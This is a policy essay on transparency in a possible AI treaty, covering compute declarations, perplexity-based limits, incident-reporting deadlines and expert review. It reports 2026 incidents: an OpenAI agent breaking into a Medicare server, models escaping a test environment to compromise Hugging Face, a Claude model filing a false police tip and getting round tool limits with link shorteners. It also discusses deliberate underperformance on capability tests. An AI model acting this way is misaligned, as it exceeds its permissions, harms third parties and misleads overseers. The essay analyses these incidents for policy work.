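Legal force may not explain all of the difference between the last two rows, because other things differ as well. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays for ozone offices in developing countries, and customs records supply most of the numbers. A biological return takes staff time across several ministries and brings the sender no money. A binding duty can also lapse when relations between states worsen. Russia suspended its part in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that both governments promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but without inspections and with data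 exchange in doubt, neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

### What an AI declaration could contain

AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. An owner could declare how many it holds, of what type and where, and balance its accounts as a nuclear operator does. Opening stock plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped units, should equal closing stock. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets a very low cut-off, allowing nobody to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job, so an owner could not escape the limit by spreading them over several buildings.

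The useful facts to declare about a data centre are its location, owner and electrical capacity. The Iranian case suggests asking for them when construction begins. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, so other governments could check at least this part of a return without anyone's permission.

Training runs need a different timetable, because a developer can start and finish one between two yearly reports. Most warnings would then come too late. MIRI's draft requires a report before any run above 10²² FLOP starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Chemical companies don't have to hand over anything comparable. Staff of the new international body would view the material under supervision, with protections against copying, and could reject the run if they did not get enough access.

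Few developers would accept that for an ordinary licensing scheme. A milder approach would use bands, as is done for phosgene. A developer could declare that a training run will fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, give its dates and site, and keep the code on its own premises, where inspectors could read it if a question arose. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness if they judge the danger to be greater, so the bands would be a reasonable starting point that parties could narrow later.

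Evaluation results and safety plans are easy to collect but hard to compare. Two developers' scores on the same test can mean different things unless each developer also reports how it ran the test. Safety plans are hard to compare because they are written in prose. A treaty body could check that a plan exists and that the developer has updated it, much as countries report on the biological weapons forms whether they have a law, but it would learn little about whether the plan works.

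The chemical schedules also suggest that different models could have different thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

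A company officer could sign the declaration and certify it under national law, and the national authority could forward it, as happens with chemicals. An officer who lied would then face a domestic court.

### Working out training compute

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (990 teraFLOP per second) in the 16-bit number format common in training, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

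Take first a large commercial run on 100,000 such chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is three times California's threshold and 30 times the EU's. The same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's absolute limit, in seven hours.

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. Sixteen chips together deliver about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hidden cluster of that size would need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, but five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The chip limit and the FLOP limits therefore support each other, since a cluster small enough to go unmonitored is too slow to break the upper limit quickly. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18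 days, which is why the draft's definition of a cluster includes chips that share a job.

An outsider can check some of the four numbers better than others. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and how fast each one is, but utilisation and running time come from the developer's own logs. If a developer declared 25% utilisation instead of the true 40%, the declared total for the run in the first example would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Electricity bills help a little, because the 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling, at 700 watts each. But a meter cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

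Drafters also disagree about what belongs in the total. Scholefield and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or also later training and even the computing power the finished model uses. MIRI's draft counts every process that adjusts the model's weights, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. It also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody could keep improving an old model. If a developer uses a number format shorter than 16 bits, which lets the chip run faster, the draft uses whichever count is higher.

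### The missing uranium

Critics of nuclear-style oversight doubt that any of this counting can work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear regime is in effect an export cartel. It works because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can keep from everyone else. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken many advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers may in time make their own. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A trained model is software, so anyone who has it can copy it without limit.

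Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this. Scholefield and colleagues note that most proposals provide for regular revision because efficiency keeps improving. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which both the United States and China must agree. The draft's curbs on algorithm research serve the same purpose, since a fixed limit restricts less each year if the methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues accept that a new kind of AI that needed few chips would make enforcement much harder.

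Hatz (2025) gives a different reply in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that much of this research does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Someone drafting a treaty benefits from learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it is a better reason to do the research than to adopt any particular threshold.

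The objection also confuses restricting access to an ingredient with knowing who is using a lot of it. The Montreal Protocol counts chemicals that many countries know how to make, and the Chemical Weapons Convention counts phosgene without trying to make it scarce. A register of large training runs could work the same way even if chips became common, as long as the biggest runs still needed thousands of them in one place or on one network.

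Copying is the more serious difficulty. Once a model's weights are on the internet, it can be on a million computers the next day, whereas a tonne of phosgene remains a tonne however many people know the recipe. AI is closer to biology, where a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, so states list laboratories and programmes in their biological weapons returns rather than tonnages. An AI developer has to declare a model before publishing its weights, because afterwards nobody can count the copies.

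Recent figures also support the critics. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A treaty that copied California's threshold would therefore miss most of a leading developer's new models. The EU's 10²⁵ would probably catch more of them, but the figures suggest that any threshold needs an expiry date.

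### Limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the results of training as well as the inputs. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The suggested measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

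Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that did come next, and averages over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. This score is also called pretraining loss, because pretraining consists of lowering it.

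On OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

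Perplexity is attractive as a treaty measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason. But the same post points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved enormously. Nearly all of that improvement came from later training, which perplexity does not measure.

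Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the centre of a reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan used, which set loss beside a general capability score that Anthropic calculates from many tests:

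| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score by any means.

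The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki's essay itself lists several weaknesses: it omits later training, companies that use different data are hard to compare, the score isn't linked to a practical task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Kaplan would combine capability scores with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors inside the companies. Kaplan would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

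Others doubt the metric itself. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards work under the White House Accord.

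A treaty that limits capability would also give companies a reason to score badly on tests, and a company could give inspectors a deliberately weakened model. One advantage of compute is that a developer can declare it before training starts. A sensible reporting system might use compute to decide which developers must report, then collect their loss and capability scores at set points during the training run.

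### Reports that already exist for AI

The EU's AI Act is the clearest binding example. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice goes from a company to a regulator, and no other government has a right to see it.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would require states to report to one another. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it. Each party must then report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention was not in force at the end of 2025, so no report will be due before 2028.

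Those reports will contain little about frontier training, because they cover what a government has done to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. Each party may choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with them by other measures. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The Conference of the Parties will decide the format of the reports. It could ask governments how many large models their companies are training, but the convention does not require it to.

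Companies themselves report under the Hiroshima framework, named after the site of the 2023 G7 summit. The G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how developers follow the code. The questions range from risk assessment and security to labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

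Twenty organisations answered in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, several large Japanese firms, the Canadian telephone company TELUS and some small consultancies. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. The answers are mostly free text, so a reader can learn that two companies test their models for dangerous abilities but not which tests more thoroughly. As with the biological weapons returns, those with the most to hide can stay away. The framework does not even have a yearly count of who should have reported and did not. A few numerical questions, such as which compute band a company's largest training run falls in, would make the answers easier to compare, though some of the twenty might then stop answering.

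## Reporting accidents and near misses within hours or days

Regular declarations come too late after an accident, when another country may need to act within hours. Many safety treaties therefore have a second, faster channel for reporting accidents. Drafters must decide which events trigger the duty to report, whether near misses count, what the deadline is and when it starts to run, and who receives the notice. They must also decide whether anyone may use a report to punish its sender, since people who expect punishment tend to report late or not at all.

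### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two and a half days, and admitted the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September 1986, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

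The IAEA's *Early Notification Convention* requires a state to report a nuclear accident only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country. This applies to private plants as well as the state's own. The government must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk, which it can contact directly or through the IAEA. It must give details such as the time, place and nature of the accident, but can send measurements and the probable cause later. Governments may also choose to report other nuclear accidents, such as those involving weapons.

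The convention requires governments to report "forthwith" but sets no number of hours and has no penalty for a government that is slow. It also requires each party to name a contact point that others can reach at any time, which mattered a good deal in Australia in 2026.

### Disease outbreaks

China took about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about the SARS outbreak that began in late 2002. Governments responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations in 2005. The regulations bind 196 states and define what must be reported much more exactly than the nuclear convention does. Health officials ask whether an event has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. States must also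 report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its own assessment. The regulations expect national officials to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should be told within about three days of a report reaching the capital. WHO can also act on news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources. It then asks the government to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it.

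The unofficial route worked better than the official one for Covid-19. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff learned of a pneumonia cluster from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission and from an international mailing list for disease alerts. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries did not see the sequence until 11 January, although the regulations require states to keep sending laboratory results. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent review panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have done so on 22 January, and that many governments then wasted February. Faster notice would have helped, but probably less than faster action on the notice governments already had.

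Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. No treaty body punished South Africa, but the next government to find a variant will know that reporting it can lead to travel restrictions.

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", require each state to designate an authority to carry out the regulations, and create a committee that helps states comply but has no power to punish. Negotiators kept the 24-hour rule and dropped an American proposal to make WHO share information after 48 hours if a state did not cooperate. The United States rejected all the amendments in July 2025.

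### Aviation accidents

Aviation has gone furthest in investigating accidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries that registered, designed and built it, as well as the airline's home country, "with a minimum of delay". It must also notify ICAO unless the aircraft is small. The same rules apply to serious incidents, such as near collisions. The notified countries may send representatives to the investigation, which should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

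Under Annex 13, the only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. Police and courts can still run their own inquiries, but they are supposed to gather their own evidence.

Crews who report near misses need stronger protection because often nobody else knows about them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a penalty for an accidental violation, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA has collected more than two million reports since 1976.

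The system is weakest when the investigating state is a suspect. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, denied it for three days, and then led the investigation under the ordinary rules. In its final report, Iran blamed a mistake by an air-defence crew. Canada and Ukraine, which had lost many citizens, were deeply dissatisfied with the report. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a developer's home government investigated an accident in a project it was funding.

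### Two AI incidents in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI had an experimental in-house model research Australian spending on medicines. The model, working as an agent (a system that acts by itself), found a way to run commands on the server behind a Medicare statistics portal. It read non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it read patient records. The breach happened early on 19 June, according to government emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

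The second incident was less serious. On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent a message through a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and entering personal data but did not mention forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the message. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

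The table applies three possible deadlines to both cases, with the clock running from discovery.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip page |
|---|---|---|
| Model acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer found out | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| Developer gave notice | 10 September (29 more days) | 7 October (9 more days) |
| 24-hour duty | Due 13 August; 28 days late | Due 29 September; 8 days late |
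| 72-hour duty | Due 15 August; 26 days late | Due 1 October; 6 days late |
| 15-day duty | Due 27 August; 14 days late | Due 13 October; met with 6 days to spare |

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was nearer 12 weeks, yet Anthropic would still have met a 15-day reporting duty. Full compliance with a 24-hour duty would have brought the notice forward by only eight days, to day 73. In Australia, it would have shortened the delay by four weeks, to nearly eight weeks.

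Drafters could have the reporting period begin when the model acts. The 24-hour deadlines would then have fallen on 20 June and 19 July, and the 15-day deadlines on 4 July and 2 August, all before either company knew that anything had happened. A company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but a fine for missing the deadline would give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely.

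### Finding out sooner

Both companies found their cases by searching old records. OpenAI began its search after its models broke out of a test environment in July and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and found incidents dating back to April.

Neighbouring countries can detect fallout and doctors abroad can recognise a new disease, but the victims of these agents noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Philadelphia's police likewise learned of the tip from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*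 (Anderson, 2026). A treaty body that could act on unofficial reports, as WHO does, would have had none in either case.

The better remedy is to require developers to look for incidents. The health regulations already require states to maintain disease surveillance as well as meet a reporting deadline. Suppose an AI agreement had required developers to keep records of what their agents do, screen those records within 30 days, and report anything serious within 72 hours. If the screening had worked, Australia would have heard by 22 July and Philadelphia by 20 August, both about seven weeks earlier than they did.

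Screening is expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. But much of that data is a backlog, and checking runs as they happen would spread out the cost. It would also give the company a chance to stop an agent before it reached a second website.

### When to call, and whom

OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notice establishing the facts, but Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information early. The company's later practice still leaves some room for delay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in October that it contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident of what it has found, but he did not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). A reporting period that starts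 when the company is confident has the same flaw as one that starts when China has assessed an outbreak, since the party that must report decides when the period begins.

Lehane's defence is that some governments prefer a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. The nuclear convention deals with this through a short first notice, followed by more detail. The Medicare case supports that approach, because a month of checking did not make the first notice accurate. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its statement later that month included credentials among the things the model retrieved.

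The email also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. A 24-hour contact point, like those nuclear and health officials use, would have avoided most of that delay. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, so it often has to work out whom to contact.

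Too many urgent calls would also be a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds, which range from using a software flaw to run commands on a server to using link shorteners to get round limits on a tool. The server case should prompt a call the same day, but the link shorteners can go in a monthly summary, where researchers could look for patterns. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research, would have developers define in advance which events count as incidents, which would at least prevent arguments about definitions in the first hours.

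### The deadlines in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. California's law sets a general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

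| Law | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
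| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

None of the three would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, but also includes models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways. New York's definition is similar. The EU's rules are about models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The Philadelphia tip hurt nobody and would probably have fallen outside all three.

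These laws also don't require a developer to warn the foreign country where the harm occurred. An American company may have to report to the EU, but the EU has no duty to tell Australia. California may pass reports to the US federal government, but the law doesn't require any further notification. Anthropic voluntarily briefed the White House on the cases that involved American agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded in Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents is currently up to them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

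Industry arrangements do not fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, has an agreement for its members to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how the agreement is used and could find no incident reporting framework at OpenAI.

Australia intends to write its own rule and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report immediately when a model goes rogue. The recommendation behind this duty is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. It covers misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer did not intend, so it could include cases that California's definition misses.

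Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to protect developers who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. But the same set of recommendations also suggests a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because he thinks these companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

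Aviation shows that incident reporting and prosecution can coexist if the law keeps them separate. For AI developers, the law could make a promptly filed report inadmissible as evidence against the developer that sent it, while leaving prosecutors free to prove the same facts from server logs. Hiding an incident would be a separate offence. The protection would have to be strong because, unlike a pilot whose plane has crashed, a developer can often expect that nobody else will find out.

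An international version would need few new arrangements. Each government would name a contact point, and the developer would notify its own government and the affected country at the same time, so that neither had to wait for the other. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and lists incident monitoring among those that benefit strongly from international cooperation. The United States and China could use their planned incident channel for these notices once it works, but Australia would still need its own channel.

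## Having reports checked by experts and by other states

Declarations need to be checked for accuracy, but nobody checks the answers that companies give under the Hiroshima framework. Where treaty reports are checked, the reviewers are independent specialists (expert review), other governments (peer review) or a mixture of the two. Most reviewers cannot inspect sites, so they rely on the report, information from outsiders and the answers to their questions.

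### One report in Geneva

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, covers matters such as fair trials, free speech and torture. The parties elect the 18 members of its Human Rights Committee, but the members serve as individuals and take no part in the review of their own country. The committee also hears complaints from individuals under a separate procedure.

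Traditionally, a government reports first, the committee replies with a "list of issues", and the government answers in writing. Many governments now use a shorter route in which the list comes first and the answers count as the report. The United States took this route for its most recent review. The committee sent its questions in April 2019, and the American report arrived in January 2021. The UN limits such reports to 21,200 words, which prevents a government from overwhelming the committee with material but not from leaving out awkward facts.

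Campaigners, lawyers and other outside groups help to fill the gaps by sending the committee their own accounts, called shadow reports, which it publishes. Committee members have little research help, so a well-documented shadow report often supplies questions they put to the government.

The public questioning took place on 17 and 18 October 2023, in two meetings of about three hours. On 3 November the committee adopted its concluding observations, a list of concerns and recommendations. For example, it repeated its request from the previous review, in 2014, that the United States set up an independent national human rights institution. The recommendations are not legally binding. The committee chose a few for follow-up and asked the United States to report on them in writing by November 2026. It grades such replies from A, for largely satisfactory action, to E, for measures that go against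 the recommendation.

The review took more than four and a half years from the first questions to the conclusions, partly because of the pandemic. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about the same time. A committee that reviewed AI developers at this pace would publish conclusions about models that were no longer in use.

### Late reports and missing money

Governments must file reports under up to nine human rights treaties, and at the end of 2019 fewer than one state in five had filed everything that was due. A committee can review a state without a report, as the Human Rights Committee did with Nigeria in 2019, but it then has to rely on outsiders for most of its facts.

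The committees could not keep up even if every government reported on time. The plan is for the Human Rights Committee to review each party once every eight years, which would require about 22 reviews a year. It completes about six per session and normally holds three sessions a year, for a total of about 18. With only two sessions, it would complete about 12, and the backlog would grow by about ten countries that year.

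This is roughly what happened in 2025, when the UN ran short of cash because members paid late or not at all, and several committees lost their autumn session. Members ended the year owing a record $1.57 billion. The General Assembly then approved a smaller budget for 2026, and in January Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the money could run out by July. The United States, the largest debtor, is also among the countries under review. An AI treaty could avoid some of this by charging a fee on each large training run, so the reviewers' income would grow with their work.

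### Experts who may not judge the target

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. Every two years it must report its emissions and its progress, although the poorest countries and small island states may report when they can. A team of experts from other countries then reviews the report. They check whether the country used the agreed methods, ask it questions, and list what it should improve next time. Other governments can also ask questions, first in writing and then at an open session.

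The rules forbid the experts from making political judgements or reviewing whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate. A country with a weak target can therefore get a clean review if it reports accurately. Governments accepted outside scrutiny partly because of this limit, since many would have refused to let foreign experts grade their energy policy.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. About 90 of the 195 parties had filed by around then, and the total passed 100 during 2025. The second reports are due at the end of this month. The United States filed in the first round but left the agreement in January 2026, so it does not have to file a second report.

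In an AI agreement that followed this pattern, experts could find that a developer had left reinforcement learning out of its compute total, but they could not object to the training run itself, even if the run was dangerous. Such an agreement might still be worth having as a first step, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk can at least agree on how to count FLOP.

### Governments that examine each other's prosecutors

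The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 is the closest parallel to states policing AI developers. It obliges its more than 40 parties to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Governments are strongly tempted to ignore these bribes, because they win contracts for national companies and the harm falls abroad. Article 5 therefore forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest, relations with other states or the identity of the company.

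The parties check each other through the Working Group on Bribery. Examiners from two countries carry out each review. They send a questionnaire, then spend several days in the country under review, asking prosecutors which cases they opened and why they dropped others. They also meet judges, company lawyers, journalists and campaigners. The whole group discusses the draft and adopts the report, and the country under review cannot block it. That country must report back on the recommendations, normally in writing after two years. If it has done too little, the group can write to its ministers, send a high-level mission or issue a public statement.

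In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over its sales to Saudi Arabia. The government cited national security. The group objected publicly, carried out an extra review and in 2008 sharply criticised Britain for not modernising its bribery law, which the group had urged it to do for years. Parliament passed a much stronger Bribery Act in 2010, but the investigation into the Saudi deals stayed closed. The group deserves only part of the credit for the act, because domestic campaigners wanted it as well.

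Elsewhere, the reviews have improved laws more than they have increased prosecutions. Transparency International, a campaign group that rates enforcement in its *Exporting Corruption* reports, counted seven countries as active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and two (Switzerland and the United States) in 2022.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new investigations under the American foreign bribery law, with room for exceptions, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. That reason is close to the consideration that Article 5 rules out. In June the Justice Department resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines that prioritize cases involving criminal cartels or harm to American companies.

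The Working Group could question the American delegates and remind them of Article 5, but it cannot make a prosecutor open a case. The most practical response came in March 2025, when Britain, France and Switzerland, acting outside the Working Group's procedures, set up a task force of their own prosecutors to work together on international bribery cases. A multinational company often falls under the law of several countries, so another government can sometimes take over a case. The EU could similarly step in to oversee AI models sold in Europe, but no foreign regulator could easily replace an American one for a model that never leaves a company's own servers.

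An AI version of the review might send two foreign regulators to read a national authority's files and ask why it closed its inquiry into a developer. Unlike ICAO's auditors, who check whether a regulator is able to act, these reviewers would ask about particular companies. They would need to come from a reasonably large pool of countries. In the two-member council in MIRI's research paper, the United States and China would review each other, and each could be lenient in exchange for leniency or harsh in retaliation.

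### Whether review changes conduct

Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons have done the most detailed work on self-reporting under human rights treaties. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), they compared countries' records of reporting and review under the Convention against Torture with yearly scores for how common torture was. Torture declined as a country went through more reviews, which suggests that repeated review matters more than any single session. They had found a similar pattern for women's rights in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018).

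In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons argue that reporting works mainly through its effects within the country, and little through shame in Geneva. A ministry that must report has to collect facts it may never have collected before, and officials learn what the treaty requires. Campaigners and opposition politicians get a fixed date to organise around. Creamer and Simmons also found that reports had become more thorough and candid over time, and that newspapers and legislators in Latin America paid attention to the reviews.

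Critics reply that states may take part in reviews because they are already improving. A newly elected government that wants to stop its police from torturing suspects, for example, is also likely to send in the overdue report and turn up for questioning. Torture would then fall as reviews accumulate, even if the committee had no influence. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often sign up for what they would have done anyway.

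Creamer and Simmons used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of review from a government's other reasons for engaging. These methods can adjust only for factors that researchers have measured, and a minister's sincerity is hard to measure. The review sessions cancelled in 2025 may offer a better test, because a lack of money, rather than the countries' own conduct, delayed those reviews.

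Case studies are less encouraging. Jasper Krommendijk traced what happened to UN recommendations in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, three countries with good records, and found that most had little effect. The exceptions were usually recommendations that a domestic campaign group or a member of parliament had taken up.

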